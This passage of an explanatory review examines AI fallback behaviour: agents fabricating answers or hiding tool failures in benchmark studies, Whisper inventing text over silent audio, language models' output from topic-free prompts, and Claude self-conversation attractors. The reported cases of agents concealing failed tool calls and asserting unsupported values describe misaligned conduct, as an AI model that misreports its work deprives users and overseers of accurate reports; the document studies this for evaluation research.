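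The four agents fabricated at very different rates on the same tasks and faults: DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5% of runs, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. Ability explains part of this, since Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer in only 18.9% of runs and so had many more failures to report. But DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, at 67.6% and 62.9%, and DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in about one in six of its failures, compared with about half for Claude Haiku 4.5.

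The comparison between fault and model also depends on which faults the researchers included. Most of the variation between faults comes from one fault, partial data. If they had left it out, the model would probably have explained more of the behaviour than the fault did.

This is roughly what Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found with visible errors. They tested 21 models, making each model's first tool call fail in one of six ways and scoring its next attempt. The type of error made little difference compared with the choice of model. (They measured recovery rather than fabrication, so this supports the comparison only indirectly.)

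Their results also show that training can change how a model responds to the same fault. Runtime errors reduced the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 24 percentage points. A version trained with reinforcement learning to use tools lost 32 points, and a version trained by imitating examples lost 58. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with typos, misleading descriptions and decoy tools in the training tasks, the loss fell to 23 points, although that training included no runtime errors. The model had become more persistent, making no further tool call in 34% of its failures, down from 47%.

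A visible error does not guarantee honesty, though Sethi and colleagues' 0.0% might suggest it does. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models questions about a file and gave them file-reading tools that returned error messages. GPT-4.1 answered without reporting the failure in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate, and Kimi K2 did so in 97.5%, the highest.

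Many of these tasks asked for an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which makes guessing easy and explaining awkward. Removing the format requirement reduced concealment in all three models that Guo and colleagues retested, in one case from 87.5% to 47.5%. With explicit instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual, the same models' concealment rates were still between 25% and 50%. The tendency nearly vanished in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark but was much harder to remove here.

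### Models and situations together

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that correlations between personality measures and behaviour in a particular situation rarely exceeded 0.3 or 0.4, and concluded that broad traits explain little. David Funder and Daniel Ozer later converted the results of several famous experiments on how situations affect behaviour to the same scale, and found effects of about the same size. So the weak effect of personality was not evidence that situations had a strong one. Likewise, the low figure for models in Kaynar and colleagues' grid does not establish that faults decide what agents do.

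*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* applies this debate to AI, noting that many moral benchmarks assume language models have stable traits. Some critics of situationism, the view that situations matter more than character, respond by including the situation in the definition of a trait. For example, a person can be reliably honest with friends but reliably dishonest on tax forms, so averaging their honesty across both situations would not accurately describe their behaviour in either.

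*Machine individuality* (2026) measures effects of this sort in language models. Every model rates every word in a large vocabulary several times. The analysis then separates the judgements all models share, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own reactions to particular words. Those reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. Rating words is very different from handling a broken database, but separate figures for models and faults would likewise not show a combined effect of the two.

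Such combined effects occur with broken tools. GPT-5 did not mention a failed download in 72.5% of Guo and colleagues' tasks when it only lacked a download tool, but in none when the file was also missing online.

The clearest case comes from Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met several conditions, while the catalogue service silently misapplied the conditions, for example by ignoring one. The agent saw only a plausible number, so it could not detect the mistake from the reply. The problem is also realistic, since 11 of the 15 public research services they probed had at least one silent fault.

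Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs. Dip and colleagues then had the *harness*, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, test each count. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total without that condition. When the harness warned the agents that a count had failed this test, they still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs. Adding permission to answer "cannot be determined" to the warning reduced this to 18.2%, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. A prompt that urged caution and allowed the same answer, but gave no evidence of a fault, left the rate at 73.3%.

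Three versions of GPT-5.6 differed strikingly in how they responded. The table gives their rates of wrong answers.

| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning and permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

Sol was the worst of the three when it had no way to notice the fault and by far the best once it had a warning. An evaluator who ranked the models by how often an invisible fault misled them would have put them in the wrong order for how they treat a number they have reason to doubt. (Sol paid for its caution: with warnings in use, its accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 98.6% to 77.8%.)

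A strong enough situation can also remove most of the difference between models. When the harness withheld any count that failed the test, wrong answers from the seven open models fell to 1.7%, and no model exceeded 4%. The fourth view is right about such cases, where the system largely determines the behaviour.

### Is a tendency that one sentence removes still a disposition?

If a short instruction can reduce dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%, it may seem wrong to say the model was disposed to give them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a disposition *canonical* when its description states both the conditions and the result, such as "disposed to break when struck" rather than "fragile".

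A canonical description of Gemini 2.5 Flash would be that it tends to assert an unsupported value when a tool reports success but returns nothing usable and the prompt gives no way to declare failure. The added instruction changes one of those conditions, so it doesn't refute the description, just as an unstruck glass staying intact doesn't refute the claim that it breaks when struck.

One could also call the instruction a mask, like the foam around the glass. Either way, the model's weights are the same with and without it. If dispositions are intrinsic, as *Finkish Dispositions* maintains, the instruction cannot have removed a disposition that belonged to the weights.

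A conditional tendency is worth calling a disposition only if its conditions are common or if it predicts behaviour in new cases. Otherwise, almost any output would count as a disposition if we described the conditions narrowly enough. Sethi and colleagues' example meets the first criterion. They examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool failed, so the conditions are those of ordinary use. The example partly meets the second, because the pattern held across company systems from banking to weather, but the study gives no reason to expect the model to lie about other things.

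A model's behaviour also depends on whether the instruction warns it of a fault and lets it abstain. Suppose a clerk writes a guess on a form that has no box for "unknown". We would blame the form if adding the box stopped him guessing, and start to blame him if it didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave a wrong count in 45.1% of runs when it was warned and allowed to abstain. Errors that remain when a model has evidence of a fault and an acceptable way to report it are better evidence about the model than errors that an instruction removes.

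An evaluator can use the same reasoning to choose faults. In the experiment that varied only what the tool returned, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and DeepSeek-V4 in 25%, a ratio of about 1.5. When the tool returned a plain message that the data was unavailable, the rates were 33% and 0%. Partial data produced more fabrication, but the plain message distinguished the two models far better. The shop's owner would therefore learn more about the agent by making the database deny access and checking whether the agent still reports a total for March than by having it return partial data.

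## Do fallbacks reveal more than the training data? Speech recognisers on silence

The four views disagree first about whether a fallback reveals anything beyond the training data. Speech recognition is a good test case because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is blank, so any words in the output came from the model.

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often produces words for silent recordings, and "Thanks for watching" is among the most common outputs. The model is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) puts downloads of its large-v3 version at about 4.6 million a month, and developers use Whisper's transcripts to train newer recognisers.

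### How Whisper turns sound into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with whatever transcripts came with it. The model takes in up to 30 seconds of sound at a time. An *encoder* converts the sound into activations, and a *decoder* writes the transcript token by token, using those activations and the tokens it has already written. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model".

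A decoder of this kind helps with unclear speech, because it has learned which words tend to follow which. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal recogniser would combine the two sources of information:

P(text | audio) ∝ P(audio | text) × P(text)

A speech recogniser's output depends on how well a text fits the sound and how common that text is in transcripts. If noise drowns out the speech, every text fits about equally well, so the model writes something common. This is how Zolkepli explains the text Whisper invents.

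Silence is different because it is strong evidence that nobody spoke. But a recogniser can learn this only if its training transcripts were blank where the audio was silent. If subtitles often appeared over silence, the model has learned the wrong output for silence and should write text that tends to accompany it, even if that text is rare elsewhere. Both explanations belong to the first view, and the second is in effect the optimal constant solution for silent recordings alone.

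OpenAI trained Whisper to predict a no-speech marker for segments that contained no speech. OpenAI's software discards a segment if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the model's confidence in its text is low. However, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that Whisper often assigns high confidence to invented text and a low probability to the marker, so the text passes the filter.

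### How often it happens

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues made the problem widely known with *Careless Whisper* (2024). In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause long pauses. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and these were more likely when more of the recording had no voice in it. In one transcript, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after the words "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." The researchers retested the 187 affected recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 still produced inventions.

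Their count was probably too low. They searched for text that changed between two runs of the same recording, so they would have missed any phrase that Whisper produced both times.

Those recordings contained speech, and rates are far higher when there is none. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper large-v3 301,317 clips of noises, natural sounds and silence, and got text for 40.3% of them. Zolkepli tested the same model on 42 clips of quiet room tone. The model output words for 26 of them (61.9%) and produced some output, if only a full stop, for all 42.

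Much of the difference comes from what researchers count. Barański and colleagues ignored outputs that were only punctuation, and they left Whisper's default settings, including its filter, mostly in place. Three other groups tested large-v3 on the same collection of 8,732 city sounds and still got different rates:

- Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output at all and found a rate of 99.97%.
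- Aparin and colleagues counted clips that Whisper's two-part filter would keep, and found about 96%.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, discarded every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6, whatever the model's confidence in its text, and found 76%.

The length of the audio also matters. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sound files to set lengths, Whisper wrote text for 11.6% of them at 10 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. A single rate for Whisper therefore means little without the type of sound, its length and the rule for counting.

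### Where the phrases come from

The text Whisper invents is repetitive. In the large test by Barański and colleagues, "thank you" made up 25% of inventions and "thanks for watching" another 10%, and ten outputs accounted for more than half. The sound had only a limited influence on the text. When the researchers changed a file's length and Whisper again produced text, it matched the earlier text less than a third of the time. Sometimes the text reflects the sound, though. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a barking dog transcribed as "dog, dog, dog".

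Some of the phrases clearly belong to video subtitles. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community", a credit from a website where volunteers subtitle videos, made up about 0.5% of the inventions, or more than 500 cases. A separate model of ordinary English gave this phrase a far lower probability than "thank you", so its frequency in the language can't explain why it appeared.

The phrases also change with the language. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy (2025) collects examples from users, including a German credit for subtitles by the broadcaster ZDF and a Romanian reminder to like and subscribe. Subtitlers often put such lines at the end of a video, after the speech has finished. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* reports that the first and third large versions of Whisper both added similar endings when transcribing a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast that contained no such lines.

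This is good evidence that Whisper learned from subtitles what to write over silence, but it is indirect, because OpenAI has not published the training data. Koenecke and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4, but those reports do not establish what Whisper itself was trained on.

A small experiment supports the mechanism more directly. Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained versions of one recogniser with deliberately mismatched transcripts. For one version, they paired many different recordings with the same wrong text, much as many silences might be paired with one subtitle credit. That version often copied the repeated text into its transcripts of new recordings.

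Subtitles do not explain every output. In the test by Wang and colleagues, 55% of the city sounds produced only the word "so", which could easily be a common word that the decoder falls back on when the audio contains little information. Both explanations probably apply, in proportions that depend on the recording.

### What ordinary tests miss

Zolkepli measured a *word error rate* of 3.5% for Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech, a standard test that uses recordings of audiobooks. The word error rate compares a transcript with the correct one:

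WER = (S + I + D) / N

Here S, I and D are the numbers of substituted, inserted and deleted words, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. For a silent recording, N is zero and the formula is undefined. The standard measure therefore does not work for silent recordings, the one kind on which Whisper nearly always fails.

Words that a recogniser invents after real speech ends count as insertions, but they are easy to miss in an average error rate. Suppose a test has 2,620 clips of 20 words each, and a recogniser adds "thanks for watching" to 1% of them. Those 78 extra words, out of 52,400, raise the error rate by only 0.15 percentage points. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting inventions separately for this reason, and because a fabricated sentence can do far more harm than the same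 number of misheard words.

The way developers prepare test audio also hides the problem. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 got stuck repeating itself, or wrote words where a separate detector detected no speech. GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the parts with speech, had such failures in 0.41% of clips. AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but keeps the rest of the sound, had them in 54.70%.

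AudioSet has heavier background noise than GigaSpeech and many clips in which nobody speaks, so it gives Whisper far more opportunities to invent text. These figures therefore don't mean that Whisper's tendency to do so is more than a hundred times stronger on AudioSet. An evaluator who used only GigaSpeech would have concluded that the tendency was negligible, even though the test had rarely given it a chance to appear.

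### How filtered training data can hide a habit

Developers often train a new recogniser, the *student*, on transcripts produced by an older one, the *teacher*. When the teacher is Whisper, they usually try to remove its hallucinations first. Distil-Whisper's developers kept only transcripts with a low enough word error rate, and NVIDIA filtered its Granary collection for hallucinations. *MOSEL* (2024), another large collection of Whisper transcripts, flags suspect segments so that developers can leave them out.

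Zolkepli argues that such filtering removes evidence of the habit without correcting it. Suppose Whisper writes "thanks for watching" over ten silent clips, and the filter discards all ten. The student's training data is then free of invented captions, but it also lacks ten examples of silence that, if given blank transcripts, could have taught the student to write nothing.

The student's response to silence then depends on how its training began. If it started with some of the teacher's weights, it may respond as the teacher does from the outset, and nothing in the filtered data would correct this. If it started from scratch, it was never taught how to respond to silence, so there is no particular reason to expect the teacher's phrases.

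This remains a hypothesis, because Zolkepli did not test any of the distilled students. There is also some evidence against it. Wang and colleagues note that Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings, though those recordings contained speech. If the hypothesis is right, the first view needs a qualification, because the source of a student's fallback would be in the teacher's training data rather than the student's own.

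### Disabling parts of the model

Several groups have changed Whisper's internals and measured the effect on the text it invents. Wang and colleagues switched off some of the decoder's *attention heads*, which let it draw on the text it has already written. The large-v3 decoder has 20 heads in each layer. With heads 1, 6 and 11 off, the share of city sounds that produced any output fell from 99.97% to 24.10%, while the word error rate on the easier LibriSpeech recordings rose from 2.12% to 3.57%.

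The researchers appear to have switched off the same three of 20 heads in each of the decoder's 32 layers, or 96 heads out of 640, which would make the cause less specific than "three heads" suggests. The heads also interact in ways that are hard to interpret. Removing heads 1 and 11 together helped less than removing head 1 alone, and removing a fourth head made invented text slightly more frequent again.

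Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made a narrower change. They compared the decoder's activations on non-speech clips that led to text with those on clips that Whisper correctly rejected, and found the few directions along which the two groups differed most. They then removed those directions while the model ran:

h ← h − α(hBᵀ)B

Here h is the activation, the rows of B are the chosen directions, and α sets how much of them to remove. For large-v3, four directions in one layer were enough. They came from a collection of environmental sounds, but removing them also cut the rate on the city sounds from 76.08% to 0.87%. However, Whisper then rejected about 11% of real speech from LibriSpeech as silence. When the researchers applied the change only to clips that Whisper already gave some chance of being silent, Whisper rejected 1–3% of real speech, and the rate on city sounds was 2.74%.

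The method works largely by raising the no-speech probability, so the filter discards more output. It may therefore have made Whisper better at recognising silence without weakening the model's association between silence and subtitles.

Part of the problem seems to arise before the decoder. Aparin and colleagues adjusted a few features in the encoder's activations, which reduced the share of 26,963 clips without speech that got past Whisper's filter from 86.88% to 27.33%. The change also made English transcription somewhat worse and Chinese much worse, with the character error rate on one Chinese test rising from 9% to 60%.

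These interventions provide causal evidence about how Whisper hallucinates text over silence, but much weaker evidence about why it learned to. Disabling almost any component it needs to produce text would reduce what it writes over silence.

### Retraining as a test of where a fallback comes from

Changing the training data tests more directly whether a fallback reveals anything beyond that data. Early versions of Whisper kept guessing speakers' names and almost always got them wrong. Many training transcripts included the speaker's name, although the audio rarely revealed it. Radford and colleagues removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names.

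On the second view, the old habit of guessing who is speaking might remain in the model and return when the audio is silent. The invented text that Barański and colleagues collected includes "transcript Emily Beynon", but this looks like a transcriber's credit, not a guess about the speaker. OpenAI could test this view by playing silence to versions of the model from before and after the change.

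Zolkepli's experiments are much larger. Zolkepli first collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent, in 100 languages, and had speech synthesisers read the more frequent ones aloud. Zolkepli then retrained large-v3 in 33 ways, each time with two sets of data. The first set was 77% recordings without speech, paired with blank transcripts, and the rest was mostly ordinary speech. The second added 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice actually says the invented phrases, such as "thank you for watching", paired with correct transcripts.

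In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases made the model invent words less often on real recordings without speech. In 32 pairs, it also made the model better at transcribing the phrases when someone said them. The median changes were a 12-percentage-point drop in the share of clips with invented words and a 19-point rise in the share of phrases recovered.

The result is surprising because the models that produced less text on silence had been trained on less of it. Every run used 16,000 clips, so the first set supplied about 12,300 blank examples and the second about 7,500. Whisper seems to have learned more from contrasting examples, in which the same phrase was wrong over silence and right over speech, than from additional silence. To confirm this, Zolkepli would need a third set with the same number of synthetic clips, but of unrelated sentences, since the extra speech in 83 languages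 may have helped regardless of its content.

The table compares some of the models. The first column of figures comes from 4,421 real clips in which a detector found no speech. "Turbo" is a faster version of Whisper, and the Malaysian model is a version of it that other developers retrained. The retraining data included non-speech audio but no spoken versions of the invented phrases.

| Model | Words where nobody speaks | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, LibriSpeech |
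|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Large-v3 retrained without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Large-v3 retrained with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| Whisper turbo | 100% | 68.0% | 3.5% |
| Malaysian turbo | 8.5% | 41.1% | 10.6% |

The two retrained versions of large-v3 are a matched pair, and Zolkepli considers the one with spoken phrases the best of all the runs. It is one of the two exceptions to the general pattern, because its partner was quieter. But that partner missed almost half of the phrases when someone did say them.

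The Malaysian model had the same problem more severely. It also left the transcript blank for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase. These models had become less likely to write anything, whether or not someone was speaking, rather than good at detecting silence.

The reason is much the same as with the language models that learned to refuse easy questions along with hard ones. When most training examples have a blank transcript, the model can lower its loss quickly by shifting towards writing nothing for any input, without learning to tell silence from speech. Wang and colleagues produced the extreme case by retraining Whisper's whole decoder on non-speech alone. It then wrote something for only 0.01% of the city sounds, but its word error rate on speech was 100%. Retraining only the three groups of heads left speech recognition almost unharmed and reduced the share of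 city sounds for which Whisper wrote something to 15.51%.

That success is hard to reconcile with Zolkepli's finding that retraining only the attention components hardly reduced the invented text. The model invented much less only when the *feed-forward* layers, which process each position separately, were retrained too. The habit probably has no single location that every method would find.

Retraining can also replace one fallback with another. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) is a version of Whisper retrained to transcribe speech word for word. On the recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text, it invented nothing harmful but got stuck in repetitive loops on 10 of them.

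The retraining shows that different data can change the fallback, but not that the original data caused it. Enough blank transcripts would suppress Whisper's invented text whatever its source. Frieske and Shi's experiment, though small, is better evidence about the cause, because they added the mismatched text themselves and the recogniser then reproduced it.

### A habit without a goal

Whisper's response to silence counts as a disposition because it is a property of the model's weights and is stable enough that Barański and colleagues could build a list of phrases to delete from transcripts. It also shows that Whisper never properly learned when to write nothing, which ordinary tests miss. But the response mostly reveals something about the training data, as the first view predicts.

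Under the persona view, one could say that silence makes Whisper write as a subtitler would at the end of a video. This description adds little here, because we can already predict the subtitler's words from the training data.

None of this is evidence about goals, even when the invented text is disturbing. Koenecke and colleagues found violent or sexual content or demographic stereotypes in 19% of the invented passages. In one, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that someone had killed a number of people. Whisper receives only a recording and perhaps some earlier text, and usually has no information about who will read the transcript or what depends on it. Its fallback therefore has little opportunity to vary with what is at stake, and variation of that kind would suggest a goal. So the umbrella passage is not a sign of hidden hostility, though some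 readers would suspect it if a chatbot had written the same thing unprompted. For the same reason, Whisper's behaviour on silence cannot show that a more capable system, which has information about its readers and the stakes, lacks goals.

### Which comparison would separate data from disposition

Existing comparisons between recognisers change too many things at once. Koenecke and colleagues found no similar invented text when they ran the 187 affected recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, but those services differ from Whisper in both design and training data. The comparison was also unfair to Whisper because it used only recordings on which Whisper had failed. Even a closely related model can do well on recordings selected this way. Among clips that Zolkepli collected because large-v3 got stuck in a loop on them, turbo looped on only 17.2%.

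The recogniser's design seems to matter. Wang and colleagues tested one that uses *connectionist temporal classification* (CTC), which assigns each short slice of sound either a piece of text or a blank. It produced text for 13.52% of the city sounds, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, disrupted the encoders of a CTC recogniser and of another with a different kind of decoder. The output became garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 outputs they judged was a fluent invention. Fluent inventions may need a decoder that is a strong language model, as Whisper's is. However, damaging an encoder differs from giving it silence, and these recognisers also had different training data.

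Canary, a recogniser whose developers avoided web-scale data, also writes text over recordings without speech. *Less is More* (2024) reports that it wrote about 96 characters per minute on such recordings, compared with 115 for Whisper large-v3. Training Canary with added noise reduced its rate to 71.

A better experiment would keep the design fixed and change only the text that accompanies silence. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible by publishing a family of recognisers with their code and training data. Researchers could train one copy on the data as it is, a second with every subtitle credit over silence replaced by an unrelated sentence, and a third with those transcripts left blank. If the second copy outputs the new sentence over silence, the data supplied the words. Researchers could then train recognisers of several designs on identical data, starting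 each design from several random sets of weights. If some designs consistently output text over silence more often than others, the data alone would not explain the difference.

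## Are fallbacks stable and specific to each model? Language models with little or corrupted context

Whisper adds the same few phrases to silent recordings so regularly that researchers can list them. If a language model's fallback is a disposition in the same sense, it should recur when an evaluator rewords the prompt or samples another answer. It should also differ from what other models do with the same input, or the evaluator learns nothing about this model in particular. A fallback can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, many language models start to repeat themselves if they write for long enough, so repetition may be a stable fallback that hardly distinguishes one model from another.

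### From repetition to invention

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked language models for more answers than existed. They began lists with headings such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and let the model continue. The rings have only five colours, so a model that filled all 25 places had to repeat itself or make something up. Other lists were of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist the researchers had invented. They tested models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and sorted the items into correct answers, repetitions and hallucinations (wrong answers that had not appeared before).

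Small models mostly repeated themselves, and larger ones invented more. On the lists about invented people, hallucinations rose from about 15% of items in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of the models declined to answer. Longer training had a similar effect. An early copy of Pythia 6.9B mainly repeated items, while later copies gave more correct answers and also more invented ones. Training models to follow instructions also usually shifted them from repetition towards invention. Ivgi and colleagues place *degenerate text* between repetition and hallucination. It follows a pattern without repeating itself exactly, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter.

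Llama 3 70B was an exception. After instruction training, it listed fewer items of every kind because it stopped early or changed the subject. That is closer to an honest failure, but the share of listed items that were invented stayed about the same.

Within a single list, the order runs backwards. A model typically gives correct answers, then invented ones, and finally repeats itself. To test this, Ivgi and colleagues labelled each item 3 if it was correct, 2 if it was invented and 1 if it was a repetition, and calculated

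ShiftScore = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ₊₁ ≥ fᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the label of item i, n is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For every model and dataset, the scores differed from those of randomly ordered lists, with p-values below 10⁻⁸.

The printed formula gives a higher score when labels rise or stay the same, but labels fall in the predicted order. If this is more than a misprint, the test mainly shows that items of the same kind come in runs. The researchers' plots of individual lists do show the predicted order, but the task produces part of it, because a model cannot repeat an item before it has listed one and can name only five correct colours before it has to do something else.

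The type of fallback also depends on factors other than the model's weights. Sampling tokens more randomly made Pythia 12B repeat itself less and hallucinate more. Surprisingly, nearly all the instruction-trained models invented more items when told to list only facts they were sure of and then stop.

The ordering is therefore fairly stable across model families, but it reflects how strong a model is, which an evaluator can measure more easily in other ways. Two models of similar strength should both invent manga by Haru Tanemura, so the invention is weak evidence about either of them. These models also predate developers rewarding abstention in the ways described earlier, and a current model might behave more like Llama 3 70B.

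### What models write from almost nothing

Near-empty prompts distinguish models better. Kwon and Zou, in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models 36 short prompts that named no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." or a single punctuation mark. They left out the chat template because with it the models tended to ask what the user wanted. They sampled 16,000 texts from each model. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, labelled each text by subject. Models from Anthropic and Google labelled a sample, with broadly similar results.

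The four families wrote about noticeably different subjects. The table gives each family's most distinctive subject, the share of its programming texts at an advanced or expert level, and the average length of the phrases it repeated when it got stuck in a loop.

| Family | Distinctive subject | Advanced or expert programming | Length of repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%) | 68.2% | 42 characters |
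| DeepSeek | religion (4.6%) | 56.4% | 143 characters |
| Llama | literature (9.1%) | 27.6% | 218 characters |
| Qwen | multiple-choice exam questions | 35.7% | 250 characters |

The models also differed in smaller details. When DeepSeek's models wrote about programming, they favoured Fortran, a language from the 1950s, while Llama and Qwen favoured Python. GPT-OSS wrote almost no fantasy or romance, but Llama wrote a good deal of fantasy.

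Loops are also specific to model families. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. This happened in 6.8% of all texts, but the rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. Once a loop began, it nearly always continued to the length limit. GPT-OSS often repeated empty code blocks, while Qwen repeated polite closing phrases with emoji. Llama sometimes repeated links to personal social media accounts, and one text contained links to real Facebook and Instagram accounts. Looping occurs in all the families, but the repeated text can help identify the model.

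The subjects of the generated text changed little when the researchers used different prompts in the same styles. They split the 36 prompts into two halves, with equal numbers of each style, and compared the subjects that each half produced. The average difference was 0.06, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Changing the style had a larger effect. Openings such as "This article presents," led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more about mathematics and programming. A claim that GPT-OSS "tends to write about mathematics" should therefore include the kind of prompt used.

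To measure specificity, Kwon and Zou trained a simple classifier to identify which model had written a text. It identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the right model 49.6% of the time. Seven of the 16 models belong to the Qwen family, so always guessing Qwen would be right about 44% of the time, and guessing a model at random about 6%. Most of the classifier's mistakes were between closely related models. The two sizes of GPT-OSS, for example, had almost the same distribution of subjects. Kwon and Zou trained and tested the classifier on texts from the same 36 prompts, so its accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of prompt could be lower.

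A single text is often weak evidence of which family wrote it, even where the families differ. Suppose an evaluator has a religious text and thinks each of the four families equally likely to have written it. DeepSeek produces religious texts 4.6% of the time, Qwen 2.6%, Llama 1.9% and GPT-OSS less than 0.05%. The text raises the probability of DeepSeek from 25% to about 50%. It practically rules out GPT-OSS, but DeepSeek is only 1.8 times as likely as Qwen.

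These preferences are also poor evidence of what a model can do. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of any family, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. The preferences more likely come from the training data. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them, which the first view would predict.

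### Two copies of Claude

Researchers can also remove the topic by replacing the human user with a second copy of the model. A harness passes each copy's reply to the other as if a user had written it, so after the opening message each copy receives only the other's words. If many such conversations settle into the same topic or style, researchers call the result an *attractor state*, a term from physics for a state that a system reaches from many starting points.

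The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, starting from prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to gratitude, cosmic unity, Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

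Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the state to a small bias that grows each time the model builds on its own output. Suppose each message gives spiritual themes 10% more prominence than the one before. A single reply, such as an answer to a question about spreadsheets, would look almost normal, but after 30 messages the themes would be about 17 times as prominent as at the start. If this explanation is right, self-conversation is a sensitive way to find small biases, but the final state greatly exaggerates them.

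The bias is much weaker in some later Claude models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, compares models using 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The most common topic was the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%), whether the exchange was a performance for Opus 4.6 (46%), and the model's uncertainty about its own experience for Mythos Preview (50%).

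The endings also changed. Claude Opus 4.1 ended in the bliss state in 32% of conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji. In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview kept writing coherent messages about being unable to end the conversation. Conversations averaged 1,306 emoji for Opus 4.1, 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and 37 for Mythos Preview.

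The figures in the two system cards are not directly comparable, because the first gives the share of conversations that explored consciousness at all and the second gives the share in which it was the main topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the second card, puts Opus 4 at only about 35%, based on the card's chart. Still, the second card compares all the versions by one method, and they differ greatly. These fallbacks are evidently specific to a version, and an evaluator who learned about the bliss state from Opus 4 would have predicted Opus 4.6's behaviour poorly.

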